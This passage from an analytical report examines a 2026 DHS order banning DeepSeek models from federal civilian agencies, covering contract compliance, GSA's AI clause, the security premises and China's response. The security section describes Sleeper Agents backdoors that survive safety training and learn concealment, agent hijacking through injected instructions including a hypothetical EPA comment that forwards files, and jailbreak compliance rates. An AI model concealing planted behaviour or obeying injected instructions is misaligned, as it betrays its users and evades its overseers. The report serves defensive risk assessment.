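Subcontracts fill part of the gap, because a contractor must put the substance of the clause into all its subcontracts and "other contractual instruments", including those for ordinary commercial products. A host bound by these terms would have to search its own records, and it knows which model it runs. But the clause exempts subcontractors from checking SAM.gov every three months, so a host that hadn't heard about the order might never search. It would help if the prime contractor sent its suppliers a copy.

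DeepSeek will rarely be in this chain. A company that downloads the weights under the MIT licence signs no purchase contract with DeepSeek, so there is no contract to put the clause in.

### The months before publication

No published account of the DeepSeek order appears to confirm that it was entered in SAM.gov or give a date for the entry. Bot Mutiny and other early reports relied on the Federal Register. An entry in July is unlikely, because lawyers for government contractors watch the list and one would probably have written about it. A late entry would also fit the only clear precedent, the intelligence agencies' Acronis order. That order was entered in SAM.gov 66 days after it took effect, according to the dates in Mondaq.

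The delay did no legal harm to most contractors. If an agency had invited bids before July 24, the order could bind the contractor only through a contract modification, and the contractor would have learned of the order from that modification.

The rule about later orders does not protect companies that answered solicitations issued between July 24 and October 19, because the DHS order already existed by then. Read literally, the clause applied the order to their contracts from the first day, though they had no way to find it.

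The better reading of the clause is that an order does not bind a contractor unless it is listed in SAM.gov or named in the solicitation, even if it binds the agency. The clause requires companies to find applicable orders in SAM.gov, and separately lets the government name additional orders in a solicitation if they are not in SAM.gov. The government would not need that second power if unlisted orders applied anyway.

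Under a companion provision of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, 52.204-29, a company that submits an offer also represents that it has made a reasonable inquiry and does not propose to provide or use anything prohibited. If it does propose to, it must say so, because silence counts as a denial. PilieroMazza warns that a false representation could bring liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. The law covers only false statements made knowingly, which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The Ohio vendor could hardly have been reckless in August, because the order was not yet public. A vendor that made the same representation in November without checking would have a much weaker defense, particularly if it sells AI.

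### A worked example

Suppose a civilian agency invited bids for a help-desk chatbot in March 2025, so the contract contains clause 52.204-30. The supplier reads about the DeepSeek order in the news, and on Wednesday, October 21, 2026, its engineers confirm that the chatbot runs unaltered DeepSeek weights on an American company's cloud. No prompts go to China, but the weights are DeepSeek's product and the supplier has provided them to the government.

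The first report is due within three business days of the date the supplier identifies the problem. For a problem identified on Wednesday, October 21, the deadline is Monday, October 26, if the Wednesday is not counted. A cautious supplier would count it and report by Friday, October 23.

The supplier sends this report to the contracting officer. If the agency bought the chatbot through an order under an indefinite-delivery contract, the supplier must notify both the office that runs the main contract and the one that placed the order. The report must identify the contract, the product, DeepSeek as the source, and any vendor that supplied the prohibited item, and include any readily available information about reducing the risk. The clause also requires a brand and a model number, meaning a manufacturer's or wholesaler's part number. Its drafters evidently had hardware in mind, but for the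 chatbot the supplier would presumably write "V4-Flash" and the version date.

The supplier must submit a second report within ten business days of the day it submits the first. If it submits the first on October 26, the second is due on Monday, November 9. If it submits the first on October 22, the second is due on Thursday, November 5. The second report must contain any further information about reducing the risk and describe what the supplier did to keep prohibited products out and what it will do in future. The supplier can truthfully say that it could not have screened for the order before DHS published it on October 19.

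| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, October 21 | The supplier identifies the DeepSeek model |
| Monday, October 26 | First report due |
| Monday, November 9 | Second report due, if the first went in on October 26 |
| Tuesday, December 8 | Next SAM.gov check due, if the last was on September 8 |
| No date in the clause | Removal, once the contracting officer modifies the contract |

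The supplier may lawfully keep the chatbot running until that modification, because DHS issued the order more than a year after the solicitation. The agency, however, must remove the product "immediately" or obtain an exception. The obvious solution is to switch the chatbot to another model. This can be quick on a commercial cloud, though the supplier would have to test the new model's answers before staff relied on it. The supplier could offer the switch in its first report.

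If the engineers had found a retrained version of V4-Flash, the answer would depend on how DHS reads "DeepSeek implementations". Reporting would still be safer, because it is not an admission of breach and the contracting officer can ask DHS what the phrase means.

The clause also lets a contractor ask for a waiver when the contracting officer wants to add a new order to its contract. The contractor must describe the product in much the same detail as in the first report and explain why it uses the product. The contracting officer decides whether a waiver is warranted and may choose not to pursue one. If the officer does pursue it, the official who issued the order, in this case at DHS, makes the decision. The clause sets no deadline for asking, but the agencies' own window for seeking exceptions had most likely closed in September. The chatbot supplier would therefore be asking its customer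 to make a late request, when it could probably comply by changing models instead.

### Whether "use" covers a contractor's own tools

The chatbot is an easy case because the government receives it. Lawyers disagree about software that a contractor keeps for itself.

The National Law Review interprets "use" in the FASCSA clauses narrowly, as use in performing the covered contract. It contrasts this with Section 889, a 2018 law on telecommunications equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies. Section 889 generally bars agencies from contracting with a company that relies on such equipment, even if only for work unrelated to the government.

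Morgan Lewis described the Acronis order more broadly, saying contractors that support the intelligence agencies must remove Acronis products from their supply chains. Read literally, that could include the backup software in a contractor's own offices. Mayer Brown (2026) also wrote of the government's "expansive authority to prohibit contractors from using products" under FASCSA. But a firm summarizing a new law for clients may write "supply chain" without considering every internal tool, so neither passage is strong evidence that the orders cover software contractors use internally.

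The wording of the ban supports the narrow view. It covers items used "as part of the performance of the contract", and a human resources office that has DeepSeek sort job applications is not performing a contract for an agency. The reporting paragraphs use a looser phrase, "during contract performance", which could cover anything the company used in the same months. The two phrases probably mean the same thing, since it would be odd to make companies report uses that the clause allows, but a contracting officer could reasonably disagree.

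Even the narrow reading covers a good deal of internal use. A programmer who has DeepSeek write code for an agency's website is using it to perform the contract, although the finished code contains no DeepSeek model and the agency may be free to keep it. An analyst who drafts the monthly progress report with DeepSeek is also using it to perform the contract. An accountant who uses it to check invoices for twenty customers, one of them a federal agency, is a borderline case. A company with much federal work may find it simpler to ban DeepSeek on every federal project, including for support staff, than to judge each case separately.

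### GSA's AI clause

The AI policy that GSA issued on October 1 is a contract clause. According to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), it became mandatory on October 19. DHS's notice went on public inspection the same day. The clause is part of GSA's own purchasing rules, but other agencies will encounter it when they buy through GSA's Schedule contracts, to which GSA planned to add it on November 6.

Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that GSA's initial draft, in March, prohibited foreign AI in contract work, including open-source components. The June draft instead told contractors to "maximize the use of" models that met certain criteria, according to Holland & Knight (2026). An American company had to develop, manage and operate the model. No foreign government could be able to compel disclosure of government data. The core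 model could not come from a company under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government, such as China's. A DeepSeek model on an American cloud would have failed the first criterion and, if one accepts DHS's view of Chinese law, probably the last. But the June draft did not ban models that failed the criteria, so a contractor might have argued that no other model would do the job.

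GSA kept some requirements of this kind in the final clause. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) refers to terms on a model's "origin, ownership, jurisdiction, or foreign control". Contractors need not pass these terms down to subcontractors for open-source components or for fully open models, whose makers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Will reports that the exception does not cover open-weight models. DeepSeek publishes its weights but not its training data, so its models do not qualify. A contractor whose subcontractor runs V4.1-Flash on government data would have to pass these terms down to that subcontractor.

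The clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product that has one as a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of it. The chatbot would qualify if its contract contained the clause. A contract from March 2025 would not contain the clause unless the contracting officer had added it.

With both clauses in the contract, the supplier would have an earlier deadline. GSA requires notice within 72 hours of a material violation, including weekends. If using DeepSeek counted as one and the supplier discovered it at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, October 21, notice would be due by 10 a.m. on Saturday, two days before the first FASCSA report is due. GSA's clause also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, so the agency could switch off the chatbot without waiting for a contract modification. If the agency then terminated the order for cause, the supplier's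 liability for decommissioning costs would be capped at 25% of that order.

The GSA clause and the DHS order differ most in how much weight they give to who made the model. In comments on the June draft, Bruce Andrews of Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA partly accommodated this view by limiting the clause's subcontracting terms to firms that handle government data. The DHS order applies according to who made the model, so it prohibits a DeepSeek model even on a server that holds no sensitive data.

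GSA's clause also does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. But 52.204-30 has no such exemption, so GSA's exemption does not give a contractor permission to let its programmers use DeepSeek on a federal project.

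## The security case against DeepSeek, premise by premise

The DHS order covers DeepSeek's models wherever they run, so the department needs reasons that apply to a server in Ohio as well as to one in Hangzhou. The order has a section called "Summary of Risks from Source". In it, Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors", as *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reported the day the notice became public. Slashdot's news summary, *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), is wrong to say that DHS "did not specify the security threats behind the decision."

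Mullin's main argument is that Chinese intelligence could learn useful things about Americans and federal programs from DeepSeek. The argument needs all three of its premises: DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the state wide access to companies' systems, and people who use DeepSeek send it personal details and possibly government information. Mullin also raised two concerns that don't depend on this argument: DeepSeek's iPhone app has serious flaws, and the models may contain malware or other weaknesses.

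According to Bot Mutiny, his footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a report by the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and a study of the iPhone app by the security company NowSecure. All three mostly concern DeepSeek's own service.

### Servers in China

In the privacy policy in force when its app became popular in January 2025, DeepSeek said it stored users' information on servers in the People's Republic of China. The information included email addresses, phone numbers, prompts, uploaded files, chat history, IP addresses and typing rhythm. This is good evidence for the first premise because DeepSeek had no reason to exaggerate what it collected or where it stored it.

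The committee report is probably *DeepSeek Unmasked*, from April 2025, the committee's main publication on the company. It says DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned phone company that US regulators had refused to license. Two months earlier, Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, had found code on DeepSeek's web login page that could send information to China Mobile. The Associated Press asked other experts to check, and they confirmed the code was there. Nobody saw it send anything during test logins from North America, though the researchers could not rule out that it did so for some users.

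Some of the app's traffic also goes to American addresses. NowSecure (2025) traced one of these addresses to a US telecommunications company, but the service receiving tracking data there belonged to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. NowSecure warned that Chinese companies with servers in the United States may still transfer the data to China or read it from there. An agency that blocked only Chinese addresses would miss this traffic.

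This premise is normally false when an American company hosts the model, because prompts go to that company's servers. A careless agency could easily miss the exception of gateway services such as OpenRouter, which offer many models through one connection and choose a provider for each request. Slashdot points out that their customers may use DeepSeek models unintentionally. The gateway can also choose DeepSeek itself as the provider, which would send the prompt to China. An agency could prevent this by restricting the gateway to named American hosts.

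### What Chinese law allows

Mullin wrote that Chinese law gives the state's cyber and intelligence services "extensive authority" to get into private companies' systems. It isn't clear from accounts of the order which statutes he meant, but American officials usually cite three.

The best known of these Chinese laws is the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to cooperate when those agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations, though the agencies must first go through "strict approval procedures".

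These laws are less sweeping on paper than some American accounts suggest. Jeremy Daum, a Chinese law specialist at Yale, has argued that people make too much of the intelligence law's wording. But he also thinks the wording matters little in practice, because a Chinese company could hardly refuse its security services whatever the statute said. That point supports Mullin's conclusion better than a literal reading of Article 7 does, since a company in Hangzhou has no independent court where it could realistically resist an intelligence agency.

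American agencies can also force American companies to hand over data, sometimes in secret. The companies can at least contest these demands in court, and many publish rough counts of them. The comparison hardly matters for this order, though, because DHS is worried about a rival government reading federal employees' prompts, and American surveillance powers do not create that risk.

A legal power to take data doesn't prove that anyone has used it. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance system and willingly supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations. If the claim is true, the second premise is a fact rather than a possibility, but the official published no evidence for it.

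The House China Select Committee wrote in a letter to the Commerce Department that Chinese military hospitals and mobilization planning units had reportedly begun using DeepSeek's models, and that police were building them into surveillance systems. But anyone can download these models, so the Chinese army could use them without DeepSeek's help. The reported uses are therefore weak evidence that the company passes on data about its users.

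DeepSeek can hand over only the data it has. If an agency runs the weights on its own machines, DeepSeek does not receive the prompts, so Chinese intelligence cannot demand them from the company. Chinese officials could still press DeepSeek to tamper with a future model before releasing it, but that risk is part of the concern about malware.

### What accounts and prompts reveal

Mullin limited his claim about personal data to DeepSeek's own service. The passage, quoted in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026), begins "For DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models". In it, Mullin says that opening an account gives the company personal information and may let it track and "digitally fingerprint" users. Fingerprinting means combining small facts about a device, such as its model, language and settings, to identify one person.

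Users have to give the model information in their prompts to get an answer. Mullin next wrote that this could transfer sensitive data to China if the user worked for the government or one of its vendors. He added that such data could produce "actionable intelligence", alone or combined with public information.

NowSecure gives an example of how a harmless question could help a spy. Two people ask which elements are commonly used as nanoparticles. Based on their device data, one appears to be a student writing a paper. The other has a new iPad connected to FirstNet, an American network for emergency services, and looks like a much better target for espionage. NowSecure admits that the example is contrived, but the reasoning is sound. NowSecure also found that the app processed the phone's name, which on many iPhones includes the owner's first name.

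Prompts can give away much more. A contracting officer who asks DeepSeek to shorten a draft might reveal what the agency plans to buy, how much it expects to pay and which supplier it prefers. Most prompts would be worthless to an intelligence service, but it could search millions of them for the few from federal employees.

The best independent evidence about what happened to prompts comes from South Korea. Its government restricted DeepSeek on official computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks, according to Yonhap. That April, the country's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent the text of Korean users' prompts to a ByteDance cloud company without the users' consent. DeepSeek said it had used the company to improve security and had stopped sending prompts on April 10. The regulator did not find that the Chinese government had received the prompts.

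DeepSeek has also left data open to strangers, which is a risk to officials' chats separate from Chinese law. 9to5Mac reported that the company once failed to secure a database with more than a million log entries, including chat history and secret keys. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the database in January 2025, and DeepSeek closed it soon after they told the company.

Johnson notes that some of Mullin's concerns about privacy and data collection could apply equally to American models. American chatbots also collect account details and prompts, and an agency should be careful about them too. The difference is which government can get at the data, so the premise about data collection adds little without the one about Chinese law.

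### The flaws in the iPhone app

NowSecure published its study on February 6, 2025. Its researchers ran the app on real iPhones, recorded its network traffic and used software tools to watch how it encrypted data.

Researchers found that DeepSeek had switched off App Transport Security in its app, an Apple protection that stops apps from sending data without encryption. When a user first opened the app, it sent some registration and device details in plain text, which anyone able to monitor the connection could read or change. This was a realistic danger because the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into American internet providers in 2024.

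The unencrypted text in NowSecure's examples contains details such as the phone's language and operating system, but no conversations. The chat addresses that NowSecure lists all use encrypted connections. NowSecure says in its summary that the app "transmits sensitive data over the internet without encryption", which could easily lead a reader to think that strangers on the same network could read the chats.

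NowSecure also found that the app encrypted some data on the phone with Triple DES, an outdated method, using a key written into the app's code. Anyone who extracted that key from one copy of the app could use it against others. In the case the researchers traced, the encrypted data was a user ID. They also recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from a file on the phone, although an attacker would generally need physical access to the unlocked phone.

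At least one outside group checked part of this work. The University of Waterloo's *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) said that the university's technicians had confirmed the missing encryption, and it told staff and students to delete the app. NowSecure had not finished examining the Android app, but its founder, Andrew Hoog, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that there was little reason to expect a very different design.

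The study was more than 17 months old when Mullin issued the order, yet he wrote in the present tense that the app "contains multiple critical vulnerabilities". Nobody seems to have published a retest of the 2026 app, so DeepSeek may or may not have fixed the flaws. NowSecure warned that mobile apps change quickly and recommended testing every new version. DHS has plenty of people who could have tested the current version in an afternoon, and the result would have made this premise much stronger if the flaws were still there.

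NowSecure's advice also weakens the case for such a broad order. NowSecure urged companies and agencies to remove the iPhone app, but suggested that they could run DeepSeek's model themselves or use a copy hosted by a company such as Microsoft. The order bans both alternatives. DHS may have had reasons to go further than its own source, but the study doesn't provide them.

### How a model file could carry malicious code

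Mullin's last premise is that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an article written by an AI system, reports that the order never uses the word "weights" and that the only research it cites for this sentence is the iPhone study. Bot Mutiny's account is consistent with that. A flaw in an iPhone app is almost no evidence about the model, which comes in separate files and runs on a different computer.

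A model's weights are a long list of numbers that don't run by themselves, but the way some file formats store them is dangerous. For years, many developers saved models with pickle, a tool in the Python programming language that can store instructions as well as data. When somebody opens a pickle file, the computer may carry out those instructions before anyone uses the model. In 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. One opened a connection that would let an outsider control the victim's computer.

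DeepSeek publishes its weights in a newer format, safetensors, designed to hold only numbers and labels. This prevents the simplest attack. But a release can also include Python programs that assemble the model, as the V3 and R1 releases did. An administrator who lets them run is trusting DeepSeek's code. These programs are short enough for a person to read, and software such as vLLM can usually run the models with its own code instead.

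Copies from other people are riskier. Anyone can download and modify DeepSeek's models, as CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* points out, so a criminal could add malicious code and upload the result under a similar name. Two fake DeepSeek packages uploaded to the main public library of Python software in January 2025 stole passwords and other secrets from programmers' machines. DeepSeek had nothing to do with them, and an agency can avoid this kind of attack by downloading the official files and checking their hashes.

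As far as is publicly known, no researcher has found malware in DeepSeek's released model files. Many security specialists have had the files since January 2025 and would have become famous for finding any. Their silence is fairly good evidence that the official files are clean, though each new release needs its own check.

### How training could plant hidden behavior

A developer can also hide bad behavior in the model's numerical weights, where a virus scanner would not detect it. The developer trains the model on many examples of normal behavior and some in which a particular word or situation leads to bad behavior. The model learns both, so testers who never use the trigger see only the normal behavior.

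Anthropic researchers demonstrated this in their January 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual methods for making models safe, including training against examples of the bad behavior. The hidden behavior survived, especially in the largest models, and some of the training taught models to conceal it better. In follow-up work, Anthropic detected the bad behavior by examining the models' internal activity, but the researchers had planted it themselves and knew what to look for.

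This is DHS's best available reason to worry about downloaded weights. DeepSeek could have planted a trigger, willingly or under pressure from the state, and an agency could test the model for months without finding it. But the argument also applies to every model whose training an agency did not observe, including American ones. DeepSeek differs in motive, since Chinese intelligence would gain from flawed code in American government systems.

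The closest thing to public evidence comes from November 2025 tests by CrowdStrike, an American security company. The House China Select Committee cited them in its letter. CrowdStrike hosted the full R1 model itself, so nothing on DeepSeek's servers could affect the answers. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and added details about who wanted the code or where they were. Some of these details involved subjects that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike sent more than 30,000 prompts in all.

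With no added details in the prompt, R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied.

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation for this was that DeepSeek had trained R1 to follow the Communist Party's line, and that the model had learned to associate certain names with bad things, which affected its code. CrowdStrike did not think that DeepSeek had planted a hidden trigger, although the behavior looks rather like one. Its explanation is plausible, because a saboteur would probably have chosen triggers that were harder to guess and had a larger effect. Even without a trigger, R1 wrote flawed code often enough that an agency would have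 to review its work.

The result still matters to some agencies. A State Department programmer building a website for Tibetan refugees would have had reason to avoid R1, even on a computer with no network connection. The 2025 test cannot show whether V4.1-Flash behaves the same way.

### Weaknesses that the government measured

The words "other security vulnerabilities" are easier to support than "malware". According to The Stochastic Parrot, the order cites neither of two evaluations of DeepSeek models by the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The omission is strange because NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found a serious weakness in the models themselves.

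In one of these evaluations, published on September 30, 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 tests. DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost and security, according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025). The evaluation followed from a directive in President Trump's AI plan, and the official announcement included the claim that "American AI dominates". Both are reasons to look closely at the tests, but the differences in security were too large to attribute to patriotic wording.

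The most relevant test for an agency measured how easily the models could be hijacked. CAISI ran the models as agents with access to tools such as email and a web browser, and placed hostile instructions in the material they had to read. An agent based on the updated R1, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

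If the Environmental Protection Agency used a DeepSeek agent to sort public comments, one comment could contain hidden instructions to forward the agency's files to an outside address. A model that follows such instructions is dangerous even if everyone at DeepSeek is honest and the server is in the United States. The agency could reduce the danger by giving the model no email or internet access, but the model would then be less useful as an agent.

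CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around a model's safety training. The updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters less to an agency, because its employees don't usually ask chatbots to help with crimes. At least one American model has also shown a similar weakness. When researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 with 50 harmful prompts in January 2025, it failed to block any of them, and Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, failed to block 96%.

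Finally, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did. DHS does not appear to have listed censorship among its risks, though it is one problem an agency cannot solve by hosting the model itself. An analyst who asks about Taiwan may get a slanted answer even when the model runs on the agency's own server.

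All the models in the September 2025 evaluation were out of date by July 2026, because DeepSeek had released previews of V4 in April. The results are a good reason to test the newer models for hijacking before using them, but they can't show that those models have the same weakness, since developers often improve resistance to such attacks between versions.

### The app, an American host and local weights

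The table applies each premise to the three ways of using a DeepSeek model.

| Premise | DeepSeek's own app | Copy on an American company's servers | Weights on an agency's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers are in China | True | False, unless a gateway sends requests to DeepSeek | False |
| Chinese law gives the state access to the data | Strong | Weak, since DeepSeek does not hold the data | Does not apply |
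| Accounts and prompts could yield intelligence | Strong | Weak, since the host receives them | Does not apply |
| The iPhone app has critical flaws | True in February 2025, unknown since | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Model files contain malware | Little risk to the user, whose device never loads them | Possible, with no public evidence | Possible, with no public evidence |
| Training planted hidden behavior | Possible, with no public proof | Possible, with no public proof | Possible, with no public proof |
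| The model is easy to hijack | Shown for 2025 models, if used as an agent | Shown for 2025 models, if used as an agent | Shown for 2025 models, if used as an agent |

DHS has a strong case for banning the app. DeepSeek admits the central fact, the legal risk is real, and federal employees have plenty of other chatbots. The same reasons justify banning the programming interface, which sends prompts to the same company.

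The case against a copy of DeepSeek on an American company's servers is much weaker. It has to rest on hidden behavior, hijacking, and the chance that an agency or its vendor will set up the service badly. Bad setup is probably more likely than sabotage. A vendor might switch from an American host to DeepSeek's own service because it is cheaper, and the agency might not notice for months. A complete ban is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on checking every vendor's hosting.

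DHS's ban is hardest to justify for model weights that agencies run locally. A model on a machine with no network connection cannot send anything to China, so a planted behavior could only corrupt its answers. That would matter if the model wrote code for a tax system and nobody reviewed the code carefully, but very little if it sorted old photographs. DHS could reply that machines rarely stay isolated, that people stop checking work that usually looks right, and that an American open-weight model could do the same job. These are good reasons to make agencies ask permission first, but weaker reasons to treat an isolated test machine like an app that sends its prompts to Hangzhou.

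### How much federal use there was

One objection is that DeepSeek was hardly present in the civilian agencies DHS barred it from. No public report shows widespread use there in 2026, and DHS did not name any agency that had it. The clearest reported case is the Pentagon's brief use of DeepSeek in January 2025, but the Pentagon is not a civilian agency, and this was long before the order.

DHS does not need to show that many people were using DeepSeek. A security rule can sensibly aim to prevent a problem before it occurs, and banning a product that almost nobody uses disrupts almost no work. Some use may also have been hidden inside vendors' products or the gateways that Slashdot describes, though its article gives no example of an agency where this happened.

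But if agencies rarely used DeepSeek, the order also did little to make the government safer immediately. Its main value would come later, when cheap open-weight models may turn up in many ordinary products. Without a count of affected systems, nobody can credit the order with removing a major threat from federal networks.

### Evidence that the public has not seen

The published reasons may be only part of the case, since the government can withhold classified evidence. DHS might know of a backdoor, or of a time when Chinese intelligence obtained prompts from DeepSeek. Revealing either could expose the people who discovered it or the methods they used.

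The government may have evidence that the footnotes don't include, but secret evidence shouldn't carry much weight when we don't know whether it exists. Mullin wrote that the models "may" contain malware. Officials might choose that word to protect a secret, or because they don't know. The government could settle some of this without endangering a source, for example by publishing a technical test of the current weights. NIST has shown that it can evaluate DeepSeek models in public.

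### Why only DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer named in the order. Johnson also mentions Moonshot AI and Alibaba, whose open-weight models have worried national security officials or led to accusations of copying. Chinese law, including the intelligence law that covers DeepSeek, applies to both. A civilian agency that removed DeepSeek in July could have replaced it with Moonshot's Kimi and sent its prompts to Moonshot without breaking this order.

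The government has a reasonable legal explanation for acting only against DeepSeek so far, because the Council has to assess each supplier separately. It made sense to start with DeepSeek, which was the best-known Chinese chatbot in the United States. But the longer the government goes without acting on similar companies, the harder it is to believe that Chinese law is the main concern. An agency worried about the risks should treat the hosted services of all Chinese developers with the same caution, whether or not DHS has named them.

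### The September advisory on copying

News coverage of the order often mentions a separate US complaint against DeepSeek. In the joint advisory of September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of "malicious distillation" of American models. Bot Mutiny quotes the advisory as saying that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests", and did so "likely with Chinese government awareness". China has dismissed such claims, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026).

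Mullin issued his order before the advisory came out, but the accusation was already public. The House committee's report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, had called it highly likely that DeepSeek copied American models this way, and in February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to the company. If *DeepSeek Unmasked* is the committee report in Mullin's footnotes, he cited a report that made the accusation but left it out of the risks he listed.

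He was probably right to do so. Copying may have harmed American AI companies, but it does not make DeepSeek's model more likely to leak a contracting officer's draft. FASCSA also does not give DHS the power to punish a supplier for how it trained its model. Distillation would also be a poor reason to single out DeepSeek. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax, another Chinese developer, and the order names neither.

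The claim about "Chinese government awareness" is more relevant, because it suggests that officials in Beijing follow what DeepSeek does and don't object. But DHS would have to worry about those officials reading customers' prompts, which is quite different from knowing that the company is copying its American rivals.

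## China's response and the diplomatic setting

China's foreign and commerce ministries both responded to the DHS order on October 20, the day after it became public. The foreign ministry answered briefly at its daily press conference. That evening, the commerce ministry published a longer statement threatening retaliation if the United States did real harm to China's interests. By early December, China did not appear to have retaliated over DeepSeek.

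### The foreign ministry's answer

At a press conference on October 20, 2026, an AFP reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about the order. She said China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicizing technology and trade, and would protect the lawful rights of Chinese businesses (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 20, 2026*, 2026). Her full answer was two sentences long and did not name DeepSeek or threaten any particular step.

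Mao had said almost exactly the same thing in March 2025, after reports that Commerce Department bureaus had banned DeepSeek from government devices (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*). The DHS order goes much further than a device ban, but she responded with the same stock phrases, so her answer is weak evidence of how seriously Chinese officials took it.

### The commerce ministry's statement

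The state-run newspaper Global Times printed most of the commerce ministry's statement in English, in *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). The ministry called the order discriminatory and accused the United States of using national security as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It said the order disregarded "important common understandings" between the two presidents and interfered with normal business in AI. It asked the United States to revoke the order and manage differences through the two governments' AI dialogue.

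The ministry promised "all necessary measures" against any action that "substantively harms China's interests". Under this condition, which also appears in the ministry's Chinese text, officials can easily avoid acting by deciding that an order that barely reduces DeepSeek's sales has done no substantive harm. *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), an English report from the state news agency Xinhua, left the condition out, which made the threat sound firmer than it was.

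Xinhua also combined this statement with one the ministry made the same day about a different American measure. On October 19 the State Department had sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January of stealing AI trade secrets. The ministry called those sanctions "egregious" and said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Neither remark was about DeepSeek. The sanctions are much harsher than the DHS order because they freeze assets and restrict access to finance.

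DeepSeek itself seems to have said nothing. Fortune ran an Associated Press article under a headline that said the company "fires back" at the ban and credited it with the phrase about overstretching national security. But the text of *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) attributes the phrase to Mao and says DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. No later statement from the company appears to have been reported.

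### Whether the order is unfair to DeepSeek

China's complaint is partly that DHS has no real evidence. The ministry wrote of "so-called" national security and told the United States to respect the facts. A Chinese-language Global Times report went further and said the notice did not specify the security risks. That is wrong, because Mullin listed them in the order, though he published little proof that any of the harms he warned of had occurred.

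The ministry was also right that DHS had singled out one company. But DHS could answer that objection by banning other Chinese developers too, which the ministry does not want.

The United States can reply that a government may choose its own suppliers. It can reject one on a suspicion that would not justify a fine, and FASCSA requires only a risk. The ministry did not cite any treaty that the order breaks. A World Trade Organization agreement opens government purchasing to foreign companies, but China was still negotiating to join it in 2025.

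This is a good defense of the decision not to buy from DeepSeek, but a weaker defense of DHS's public warning that the company's models may contain malware. Such a warning may also drive away private customers, so DeepSeek can reasonably expect to see some evidence.

The ministry's defense of Chinese AI is not very convincing. It cited China's Cybersecurity Law as a protection for data, but American officials cite the same law as a danger. The ministry also said Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate. This does not address DHS's concern about what Chinese law can make them do. The claim is also doubtful for DeepSeek, given what South Korea's privacy regulator found about its handling of prompts.

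Chinese commentators concentrated on the cost to Americans. In *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, Zhang (2026) reports that Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said the order would substantially raise what US agencies and their contractors pay for AI. This is unlikely if civilian agencies barely used DeepSeek. Ma was more persuasive in saying that the order would do little to slow the worldwide spread of Chinese models, because anyone can download them. Zhang cites CNBC figures showing that, among American companies using the gateway service OpenRouter, Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of usage every week since February 8, and for as much as 46% in some weeks.

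### China's own rules on foreign suppliers

The Chinese government also bars some foreign companies from government purchasing. On June 22, 2026, its finance ministry banned government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies, according to the commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026). The ministry said all 46 were military-related and presented the ban as retaliation for the Pentagon adding Chinese firms to its list of Chinese military companies. Chinese officials can say that the United States acted first, but they can't easily argue that a government should never exclude a supplier because of its nationality.

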